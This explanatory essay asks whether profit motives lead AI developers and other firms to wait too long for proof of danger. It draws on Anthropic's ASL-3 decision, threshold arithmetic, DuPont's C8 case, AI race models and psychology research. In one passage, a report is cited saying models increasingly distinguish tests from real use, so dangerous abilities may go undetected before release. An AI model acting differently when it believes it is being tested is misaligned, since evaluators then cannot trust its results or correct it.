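# Do Profit Incentives Make a Company Wait Too Long for Proof of Danger?

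## What does it mean to wait too long for proof of danger?

A company that earns money from a possibly dangerous product has to decide how much evidence of danger it needs before it slows, restricts or withdraws that product. Critics have long argued that commercial motives distort this decision, because the company loses sales as soon as it acts, while much of any harm from waiting falls on other people. On this view, the company keeps asking for more proof and may end up waiting for evidence that nobody could dispute. Companies reply that early evidence is often wrong and that acting on it has its own drawbacks. The disagreement is sharp in artificial intelligence (AI) because the products improve within months and evidence about their risks comes slowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments.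 If governments act early, they may impose measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed. A company judging its own product faces the same dilemma and also has a financial reason to wait.

### A launch with unclear test results

The AI company Anthropic faced such a decision in May 2025, when it was about to release a model named Claude Opus 4. It had run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would be dangerous in the wrong hands or without supervision. The worry in this case was help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed "ASL-3", its name for a stricter set of protections. It had clearly ruled out that need for every earlier model, but could not do so for this one. It could launch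 Claude Opus 4 like its predecessors, hold the launch until a longer study settled the question, or launch with the stricter protections. It launched with the protections, continued testing, and said it might loosen them if the tests came out well.

A company's response to results like these depends on its action threshold, the probability of danger at which it acts. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 10%. It adds protections if its threshold is 5%, but launches without them if its threshold is 30%. Either choice can turn out badly. If Claude Opus 4 could never have helped a weapon-maker, Anthropic's precaution was a false alarm, a response to a danger that wasn't real. The harm in that case was modest. By Anthropic's own account, the protections require some extra computing and occasionally block a legitimate question. A false alarm that cancels a launch does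 far more harm, some of it to customers. If the model could have helped and Anthropic had launched it without the protections, that would have been a missed alarm, a failure to act on a real danger.

Anthropic's rule also settled who had the burden of proof when evidence was unclear: those who say a product is dangerous, or those who say it is safe. The rule required stricter protections for any model that had reached the dangerous level, and for any model the company had not shown to be far enough below it. Unclear test results therefore ruled out a launch without the stricter protections, which a rule requiring proof of danger would have allowed.

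A rule of this kind is an if-then commitment, a promise made in advance to take a stated step once a stated condition holds. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the condition is that a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. Practical tests measure something easier than the real task, so the essay suggests leaving a buffer and starting the precautions when tests show that the dangerous ability is near. This trigger is an early-warning threshold, a measured level set below the dangerous level, at which the agreed precautions must begin.

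The buffer gives a company time to act. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. Response time is the time needed to confirm the warning, decide what to do and put the protection in place. If a warning comes six months before the harm and the protection takes four months, the company has two months to resolve its doubts. Anthropic's protections included more than 100 security controls, which take time to install. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided to build them when its latest model did not yet require them, because it expected later models to come closer to the point where they would be required.

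Anthropic did not have a decisive signal, meaning evidence of danger so clear that no informed person inside or outside the company disputes it. It is hard to say how it could have got one. The Carnegie Endowment essay describes the ideal experiment, in which novices with access to the model try to produce and release a weapon while a control group tries without the model, but notes that nobody could run it because it would mean releasing the weapon.

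### Who makes the decision

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It sells access to them through subscriptions to chat and coding services and through paid connections that let other firms build the models into their own products. It pays for the training first, hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, so a delayed launch postpones the income needed to cover that cost. Its safety framework is its published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But developers still make most of the decisions themselves. A developer knows what went wrong in training and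 how the model did on internal tests, and it keeps much of this private. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the bodies that may look over the result are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

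### What "biased toward waiting" can mean

Judging whether a company waits too long requires a standard. In an invented example, an impartial panel has seen every test a competent developer could run in the time available, and it puts the chance of danger at 10%. A decision-maker who counted everyone's losses, not only the company's, would add protections once the chance reached 5%. The company should therefore add protections, but it launches without them. It could have made this mistake for quite different reasons.

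A company may wait longer simply because it requires a higher probability of danger before it acts. Its managers might agree that the chance is 10% but act only above 30%. To detect this, an outsider needs to compare the company's own written estimate with what it then did. That is rarely possible because AI companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds, a contrast Bengio and colleagues draw with practice in aviation and nuclear power. A cruder method is to check whether the standard for pausing rises as models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes asking what a commitment written in 2020 would have counted as sufficient reason to pause. Its list includes behaviour that looks deceptive, and the post argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list. The idea is good, but the evidence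 is weak because the 2020 answer was written with hindsight. People may also revise a standard because they have learned that an old warning sign meant less than they thought. A dated document from the company itself would be much stronger evidence.

A company can also set the right threshold but read the evidence more favourably than the panel does. It would act at 5%, but where the panel estimates 10% from the same results, the company estimates 2%. This can happen without anyone lying. To detect it, one can give the same results to competent people with nothing to gain and compare their estimates with the company's. One disagreement proves little, because experts differ, but if the company's estimate is lower nearly every time, that shows a bias. Checking the estimates against what later happens would be better still. There will never be enough catastrophes to do this, but it can work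 for smaller and more frequent failures, such as how often users get past a filter.

A company can also wait too long because it looks for less evidence. Suppose its threshold is 5% and it interprets its evidence fairly, but that evidence supports an estimate of only 3% because the company skipped a trial that would have raised it to 10%. An AI company can easily do this without noticing, because test results depend on how hard the testers try. According to the Carnegie Endowment essay, a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when testers prompt it differently, train it a little further or give it more tools. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that the risk may still be high when red teams, the groups that search a system for weaknesses, find nothing, particularly if they had little access or few resources. The testing log would help reveal this problem by showing how many hours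 specialists spent, which proposed tests the company turned down, and whether testing tended to stop after a reassuring result and continue after a worrying one.

These differences affect which remedy will work. Forcing a company to publish a numerical threshold does not make it search more thoroughly for danger, and an outside panel that sees only the results the company chose to produce will be misled even if it reads them fairly.

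### When waiting is reasonable

A decision-maker with no money at stake would also sometimes wait. More information is worth waiting for when it is cheap, soon available and likely to change the decision. For the model with a 10% chance of danger and an action threshold of 5%, a four-week trial has one chance in five of raising the estimate to 50% and four chances in five of lowering it to almost nothing. The trial is worth having because it will usually spare the company and its customers precautions that protect nobody. A further written quiz that could only move the estimate to 8% or 12% would have no bearing on the decision, because the company should add protections after either result.

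A practical check is to ask the managers, before the test starts, which result would make them act. If they cannot name one, or name one that no feasible test could produce, they are not waiting for information.

The reasonable kind of waiting seems to get harder as AI models improve. The Carnegie Endowment essay describes tests ranging from quick question-and-answer sets to laboratory trials in which novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps. The quick tests can clear a weak model, since a model that answers chemistry questions badly is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. A strong model answers well, but that is only weak evidence that it is actually dangerous, so only the slow, expensive tests could still change the decision.

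It also matters who bears the risk in the meantime. A company that keeps a product off the market while it studies the results loses sales. OpenAI says it held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company that sells first and studies afterwards puts the risk on the public instead. Holding back a launch does not fully protect people, though, since the developer's own staff may be using the model. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some launches also cannot be undone, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing them.

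A company can often take precautions while it waits for a better answer, as Anthropic did when it applied protections to Claude Opus 4 while continuing to study the model's risks. A company that says it needs more evidence before it does anything should have to explain why a reversible precaution will not do in the meantime.

### Three claims that travel together

The full argument against commercial developers combines three claims: profit incentives make a company demand more evidence of danger, decisive evidence tends to come too late or never, and thresholds fixed in advance can correct this. People who accept one claim usually accept all three, but each can be true without the others.

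The claim about profit rests on the idea that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears a direct competitive cost while the benefits go to society at large, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, puts it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that managers probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. Some people close to the decisions share the worry. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and according to IBTimes UK, employees told her outlet, Axios, that they feared leaders would put profits before safety. These fears don't show what leaders have actually done, however, and Anthropic responded that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Staff also disagree on the remedy.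 Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes some who would restrict access to the strongest models and others who question whether to train stronger ones at all. The companies' public conduct is mixed too. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. An outsider who sees only these two decisions cannot tell whether the later model met the standard that the earlier one missed or whether the standard changed.

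Even if the claim about profit is true, the bias might do little damage. If dangerous models showed clear signs of danger early, even a company that required far too much evidence before acting would still act in time, because the evidence would soon meet any threshold it chose. The bias becomes dangerous only when the evidence stays unclear until late.

If signals of danger came late or never, a government laboratory or a charity that insisted on a decisive one would miss the same dangers as a company that did. In AI, one reason to expect unclear evidence has nothing to do with revenue. Bengio and colleagues write that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release.

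Advance thresholds could be useful even if profit distorted nothing, because people decide badly under a deadline and a rule written earlier saves them from having to argue about what to do. They could also fail even if both of the other claims were true. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic, in justifying its February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, said it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. If the company that bears the burden of crossing a threshold also judges whether it has crossed it, the motive that used to raise the threshold for action can bias the measurement instead.

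## Why might profit raise the level of proof a company demands?

The company in the invented example above acted only when it put the chance of danger above 30%, while a decision-maker who counted everyone's losses would have acted at 5%. Both could be reasoning correctly. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is real. Let p be the probability that it is real. Doing nothing then loses p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when p × L is larger than C, which means when p is larger than C/L. The action threshold is therefore C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents.

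This formula simplifies by treating a certain loss of $1bn and a 1% chance of losing $100bn as equally bad, and by assuming that the precaution works completely. If a precaution removes only half of the loss, the threshold doubles. Profit enters the formula through C and L, which have different values for a company and for the society around it.

### One danger, two thresholds

In this example with made-up numbers, a company is deciding whether to hold back a model that might be dangerous. Holding it back would cost the company $2bn in profit, while a catastrophe caused by the model would cost it $20bn in damages, lost business and share value. For society as a whole, including the company, holding the model back would cost $3bn, because customers would also lose $1bn of benefit beyond what they would have paid. The catastrophe would cost society $1,000bn.

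| | Cost of acting (C) | Loss prevented (L) | Action threshold (C/L) | Evidence needed, starting from a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $2bn | $20bn | 10% | Multiplies the odds by about 111 |
| Society | $3bn | $1,000bn | 0.3% | Multiplies the odds by about 3 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which uses the odds of danger, meaning the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it isn't. A 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. The company's threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 111 times as high, while society's threshold of 0.3% means odds of about 3 to 997, only three times as high as at 0.1%. A test result multiplies the odds by how often it appears when the danger is real, divided by how often it appears when it isn't. A worrying result that appears for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones therefore multiplies the odds by four.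 One such result raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.4%, so society should act. The company needs four independent results like this to reach its threshold, because three raise the probability only to about 6%.

Few single tests could satisfy this company. To multiply the odds by 111, even a test that flags every dangerous model must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless model in 111. A question-and-answer test will wrongly flag far more than that if most strong models do well on it, whether or not they are dangerous.

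When the chance of danger is between 0.3% and 10%, the company waits even though society would want it to act. At a 5% chance, doing nothing costs the company $1bn on average and society $50bn. The company waits because acting would cost it $2bn. Its managers have correctly worked out what is best for their shareholders, without misreading the evidence or lying.

The company's lower C, however, gives it some reason to act too early, because the company ignores the $1bn that its customers would lose. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when these two errors cancel for a firm without rivals. The firm acts at the best time for society only if the harm to others, divided by the firm's own liability, equals the benefit to customers divided by the firm's profit. In the illustrative case, the first ratio is 49 and the second is one half. They would be equal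 if the company stood to lose about $667bn in a catastrophe instead of $20bn.

### Why a company's own loss has a ceiling

A court cannot collect more than a company has. In his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell examined people and firms that are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause. He showed that such a firm has too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in risky activity, because it can lose no more than its assets, however great the harm. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since the insurance would partly cover losses that the firm would never have paid.

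If the possible catastrophe in the illustrative case grows from $1,000bn to $2,000bn, society's threshold falls from 0.3% to 0.15%. The company's threshold stays at 10%, because it would lose the same $20bn either way. The gap is therefore widest for the worst dangers. A very valuable company has more to lose, so the cap on its losses matters less for harms of moderate size.

L can also be well below the ceiling because the company may never have to pay, or may pay only decades later. It may never pay if nobody discovers the harm or proves who caused it, and money due in decades is worth much less today. A company that seeks only profit would multiply the possible penalty by the chance of having to pay it, then discount the result for the delay.

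A high threshold also gives a company less reason to look for danger. Suppose the company thinks there is a 0.1% chance of danger and a study might raise its estimate to 5%. Society would want the study, because it would want action at 5% but not at 0.1%. The study has no value for a company with a threshold of 10%, because the company would carry on after either result. The study might also harm the company, since a court or regulator could later use a written finding of danger as evidence that the company knew. Rules that hold a company responsible for what it should have known can weaken the motive to avoid such studies.

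### DuPont and C8

Economists rarely see the figures managers had when they made such a decision. The chemical company DuPont is an exception, because lawsuits made thousands of its internal documents public. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, first circulated in 2017, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used those documents to reconstruct a decision DuPont made in 1984. They also interviewed people involved in the dispute and analysed press coverage to see whether the executives' reputations had suffered.

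The chemical was PFOA, which DuPont called C8 and used to make Teflon. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that it enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that C8 built up in the human body and did not break down. In 1981, the company monitored the babies of seven workers who had been pregnant while working with C8, and two of the babies had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found C8 in it.

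The heads of DuPont's business units then met to decide whether to stop using C8, continue with measures to reduce the pollution, or continue without them. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They chose to continue without the measures, and the company more than doubled production.

DuPont's managers estimated at the time that replacing C8 would put $100m to $200m of profit a year at risk. Shapira and Zingales calculate that this profit was worth between $760m and $1.5bn in 1984. The penalty turned out to be about $1bn, but the company didn't begin making substantial payments until 2017, and $1bn paid then was worth about $100m in 1984. Shapira and Zingales conclude that polluting without the reduction measures was profitable as long as the executives saw less than a 19% chance of being caught and punished.

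This is the C/L formula with a different probability in it. The figures imply that the measures would have cost roughly $19m, and $19m divided by $100m is 19%. In DuPont's case, the 19% is the chance of having to pay for the harm, while the action threshold in the illustrative case is the chance that the danger is real. A company can be nearly certain that its product is dangerous and still find it profitable to wait, if it expects to avoid paying for the harm.

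On the study's figures, however, society would have been best off if DuPont had kept producing Teflon but cleaned up its pollution. The 2017 version put the health costs at about $350m, far more than the reduction measures would have cost but less than the profit from Teflon. To be cautious, the study counted only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts. For each year of high exposure, for example, it estimated 21 additional cases of kidney cancer in a community of that size. It left out environmental damage and the suffering of people who were ill but survived.

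Shapira and Zingales found that DuPont also chose not to invest in studying C8 further. When it later detected C8 around the plant at levels above its own guideline of one part per billion, it kept using the chemical and worked on revising the guideline. American law at the time relied on chemical companies to report damaging information about their own existing products, which gave the companies a reason not to pay for tests.

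The study is good evidence that waiting can be profitable, but weaker evidence that DuPont's executives waited because they had calculated this. Nobody knows what chance of punishment they expected, and the 19% is the researchers' own reconstruction. The documents show real uncertainty about the size of the harm, and a memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. Executives who believed that may have been fooling themselves about the evidence, which is a different problem from demanding too much of it. The study also covers a single case, which researchers could examine only because the company ended up in court. DuPont was still a useful choice because it was a respected company that cared about its reputation, so standard theories of deterrence would have predicted better behaviour.

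### What rivals add

DuPont's executives worried mainly about losing a profitable line of business. AI developers also worry about losing their place to a rival, and this competition can raise C and lower L. If customers who leave during a delay never come back, the delay costs more than a few months of sales. If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint prevents only part of the harm. If C doubles to $4bn and L halves to $10bn in the illustrative case, the company's threshold rises from 10% to 40%.

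Society also gains less from one company's restraint if a rival goes ahead anyway, and companies use this in their defence. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the company's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework by saying that restraint by one developer "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. The argument is sound if the rivals are close behind and would take no more care, but every developer can make it at the same time.

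*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this problem as a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. The model also assumes that the firms see enormous value in being first.

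When more firms enter, each one puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, explains that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so each firm may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

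The model leaves out several things that matter here. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe it as an extension of a static game, so firms don't watch and respond to one another as the race goes on. They also receive no warnings during the race. The model therefore shows why a firm would accept more danger, but not how it would respond to a worrying test result. It also treats safety work only as something that slows a firm down, so safety work can't win customers. And the finding about the number of firms depends on how the model is built. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless.

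Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing that people often conflate. A developer bears only part of the danger it creates, and it stands to win a prize for beating its rivals. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it, which is close to the developer's action threshold. A requirement of 1% means that the month must lower the total hazard by 0.01. A developer that counts the whole danger and merely prefers money sooner requires 0.25%. With three developers that each count a third of the danger, the figure rises to 0.75%. When they also compete for the prize, it rises to 8.3%, so the prize accounts for most of the increase in this calibration.

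In the model, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule holding all three to one pace would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the developers would choose to race at the assumed speed. The prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but only 44% when that chance is 25%. Both shares are averages over the order in which one removes the two causes.

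A developer's threshold also depends on what it can see its rivals doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance a technology, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does too. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would stay behind for too long before its rival followed.

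Competition can also hold firms back. In the two-firm model by Choi and colleagues, a release shows whether the technology is safe. If the firms use similar technology, each can learn from the other's release, so each may prefer to let the other go first. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, and then to releasing nothing, which is also what they would choose together at that level of danger. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, which would not be true of an AI model whose weights are public.

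The right remedy depends on whether a firm is ignoring harm or fearing its rivals. In a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, Qi finds that a charge equal to the harm would make firms account for that harm but would not remove their fear of being beaten. The paper assumes that a model becomes safer as its quality improves, which is doubtful for dangerous abilities that grow with quality. Its finding about the charge is still plausible, because a firm that pays for all the harm it causes would still lose the market if it arrived second.

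### The value of waiting for information

The formula C/L compares acting now with never acting. A company can usually also wait for better evidence and then decide. Economists have studied this choice since Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 article on building in natural areas. A developer that waits can still build later, but if it destroys a valley and people then learn how much the valley was worth, they can't get it back. Arrow and Fisher showed that this makes preserving the valley more attractive than it appears from a simple comparison of average costs and benefits.

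In a 2000 article on environmental policy, Robert Pindyck described two kinds of irreversibility that have opposite effects on when to act. Money spent on pollution controls can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait, but pollution can also stay in the environment for centuries, which is a reason to act early. Which reason is stronger depends on the numbers in each case. Both apply to a product that may be dangerous, but a company that considers only profit will weigh the full cost of precautions and only the part of the lasting harm that it would have to pay for.

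In the illustrative case, suppose the chance of danger is 15%, which is above both thresholds. If the only choice were to act now or never, the company and society would both act. Now suppose that a study will settle the question in a year, and that money spent on the precaution can't be recovered. The company pays $2bn if it acts today. If it waits and the danger isn't real, it pays nothing. If it waits and the danger is real, it pays $20bn if the harm has already struck, or $2bn if there is still time to act. The company does better by waiting unless a real danger has more than a 63% chance of striking within the year. For society, with its own figures, the limit is 1.7%. Waiting for information can be sensible for both, but profit makes it look sensible in many more situations.

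A cheap temporary precaution changes this result. If the company can protect people during the year for $0.2bn, it should do so whenever a real danger has more than about a 7% chance of striking in that time. A company that treats every precaution, including a reversible restriction, as a permanent withdrawal will therefore wait too long even by the standard of its own profits.

DuPont's executives had reason to act quickly because the harm from C8 was irreversible. They didn't know how much illness it caused, but they knew that it stayed in the body and in the environment. More years of study would therefore have let more of it build up, with no way to remove it.

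Investment theory also predicts that a company facing great uncertainty will delay the investment itself. A developer unsure whether its next model is dangerous would then delay the release out of self-interest, which would protect the public. A race can reverse this. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan examines why the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it might end in catastrophe, and models a race in which each side tries to move first. Tan writes about states, but a company that expects to lose its market by waiting is in a similar position.

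### When early action is profitable

In the calculation so far, acting only costs the company money. Defenders of commercial incentives reply that a company can lose far more by acting late, because customers may leave, victims may sue, and insurers may raise their prices. The formula can include all of these effects. If a reputation for caution brings the company in the illustrative case $1.5bn of additional business, the net cost of acting falls from $2bn to $0.5bn and the company's threshold falls from 10% to 2.5%. If the additional business is worth more than $2bn, the company should take the precaution even without any evidence of danger.

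Liability can even make a company too cautious. If the possible harm is $5bn, the company would have to pay all of it, and the costs of acting are the same as before, the company acts when the chance of danger is above 40%. Acting benefits society on balance only above 60%, but the company ignores what its customers lose when it acts. There is therefore no general reason to expect a company to demand too much proof of harms that it can pay for and that victims can trace to it, and it may withdraw useful products too soon.

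Insurance can help by giving a second company, the insurer, a reason to worry about the danger. If the insurer charges careless firms more, early precautions cost those firms less overall because they lower the premium. But the policy covers losses only up to a limit, and the insurer needs evidence of danger to set a price. For a harm that has never happened, it has to rely on much the same uncertain test results as the developer.

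How much customers' trust helps depends on who the customers are. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the market for AI into businesses, consumers, governments and the developers' own internal use, and finds that demand for safety and security differs between them. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that won't leak its clients' data, but much less reason to pay more for one that won't help a stranger make a weapon, because any harm from the weapon would be spread over the whole population. Trust also helps only if customers can tell a careful developer from a careless one before they buy.

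Shapira and Zingales argue that reputation works as a deterrent when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails when harm is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. By the time the news about C8 came out, the DuPont decision-makers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. Reputation might be a stronger deterrent for AI companies. If an AI system caused a disaster within months of its release, and investigators could trace the disaster to that system, the managers who approved the release would still be in their jobs. In that case, the comparison with DuPont would exaggerate the motive to wait. The comparison fits better where harm builds up slowly, or where nobody can show which developer's model was responsible.

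A company loses less by holding back if its rivals also slow down. UChicago Harris reports that in the Bueno de Mesquita model, rivals do so when a firm can convincingly commit to caution. Gan finds that rivals slow only part of the way, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. Because the models differ, it is hard to say how much a company could gain by slowing down first. Both give a reason why a company might sincerely want regulation that it would not impose on itself, because a common rule protects it from losing customers to a less careful rival.

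## Why do people inside an organisation ask more of bad news than of good?

Some of the DuPont managers who met in 1984 may have sincerely believed that low-level exposure to C8 was harmless. A company can wait too long for proof of danger without anyone choosing profit over safety, simply because its managers check unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions people want to reach.

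### A test strip that never changed colour

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told volunteers that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which seemed to be bad news only for the second group. That group stared at the strip much longer before accepting the result, according to an account by the psychologist Dan Gilbert reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez also found that people with the bad result were more likely to repeat the test and rated it as less accurate.

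In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, one at a time, that carried damning information about him. They could stop as soon as they had made up their minds. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going in search of something good. An investigator could look for the same habit in a company's testing log by checking whether staff ran more tests after bad results than after good ones.

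Renner's *Biased Reasoning* describes other researchers' findings of similar reactions to results for blood pressure, cholesterol and gum disease. These studies support the general idea, but they are not exact repeats of the 1992 experiment. A 1998 study by Ditto and colleagues varied how reliable the enzyme test appeared to be. People with bad news doubted an unreliable test but accepted a reliable one about as readily as other people accepted good news. People with good news hardly noticed whether the test was reliable, so they were the careless ones. In a company, that would mean too few people questioning the tests that clear a product.

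People may also doubt bad news more than good just because it surprises them. Renner studied 590 people in Berlin who had their cholesterol measured twice, six months apart, and who said beforehand what result they expected. At the first measurement, 413 got an unfavourable result, which 285 had expected and 128 had not. People doubted the accuracy of an unfavourable result only if they had not expected it.

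Doubting a surprising result can be sensible. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a deficiency, and a test detects all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The test will flag those 10 and about 50 healthy people, so about five out of six alarming results will be wrong. A company whose earlier products were nearly all safe has a similar reason to repeat an alarming test.

Senior managers seldom see raw test results. They read reports whose writers chose what to include, so they ought to wonder what was left out. Hagenbach et al. (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, studied this with a game in which one player passed on information selectively and another interpreted it. The players interpreting the information were less suspicious when suspicion would have led them to an unflattering conclusion about themselves than when the subject was neutral.

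### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid learning the bad news. In an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang published in 2007, each participant chose between two payments. Option A gave the participant $6 and a stranger $1, while option B gave each of them $5. When participants could see both people's payments, 74% chose B.

In a second version, a coin toss decided whether the stranger's payments stayed the same or were swapped, which made A best for both people. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but 44% chose without looking. When A was bad for the stranger, only 37% chose the fair option, half as many as before. Many people seem willing to give up a dollar to avoid being openly unfair, but also welcome an excuse to keep it.

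The threshold calculation explains why a company might refuse to pay for a study that wouldn't change its decision, but not why these participants turned down free information that could well have changed theirs. They also didn't risk being sued over what they learned.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, checked whether the design of the experiment had caused the result. They paid people from envelopes so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what, and they made looking and not looking take equal effort. The share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of participants preferred not to look. Only 27 people made these choices, but the behaviour is also common in much larger samples. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) avoided the information, with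 shares in individual studies ranging from 16% to 73%.

The chance to stay ignorant makes people less altruistic, but by less than the first experiment suggested. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) analysed the decisions of 6,531 participants and found that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points on average, compared with 37 points in the first experiment.

Researchers also disagree about why people don't look. According to Grossman and Hua, inattention may account for a sizable portion of cases, and some studies, including work with Norwegian participants, found no effect. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) adds that nobody had turned the original explanation into a precise theory, so different experiments have tested different ideas under the same name.

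Two of the influences that Grossman and Hua describe matter for a product launch. People avoid information more when they are short of time. In an experiment that Grossman ran in 2014, they avoided it much less when it appeared automatically and they had to act to hide it. If the same holds in companies, a safety test that runs before every launch unless a named manager cancels it will make ignorance less likely than a test that somebody has to request.

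### Near misses

People sometimes mistake evidence of danger for a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) use "near miss" to mean an event in which only chance prevented a failure. They argue that managers count such events as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data about failures and gave one group an additional paragraph about near misses.

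The participants were operating a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive it through a storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels, according to a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen. Half had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others, yet both groups put the chance of failure at 40%. The near misses had raised the action threshold, since they made people willing to accept more risk without changing their estimate of it. A company would not notice this if it only compared its managers' estimates with those of outsiders.

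How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied this using situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves.

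The finding has held up in several settings, but much of the evidence comes from the same few people. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a column for workplace safety specialists, describes the research as unequivocal and names those same people, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, as the leading researchers. Replication by other teams would make the size of the effect more certain.

### How denial spreads through a group

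*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that a person can hold on to a biased belief much more easily when all of his peers share it, so colleagues may not correct each other's wishful thinking. In his 2013 article *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou worked out when one person's denial encourages or discourages denial in others.

In his model, several people work on a joint project and all receive the same bad news about it. Each either accepts the news or explains it away. People care about how things turn out, but they also want to feel hope rather than dread in the meantime. Those who accept the news stop working on the project, while those who explain it away feel hopeful and carry on, but are worse off later because of the mistake.

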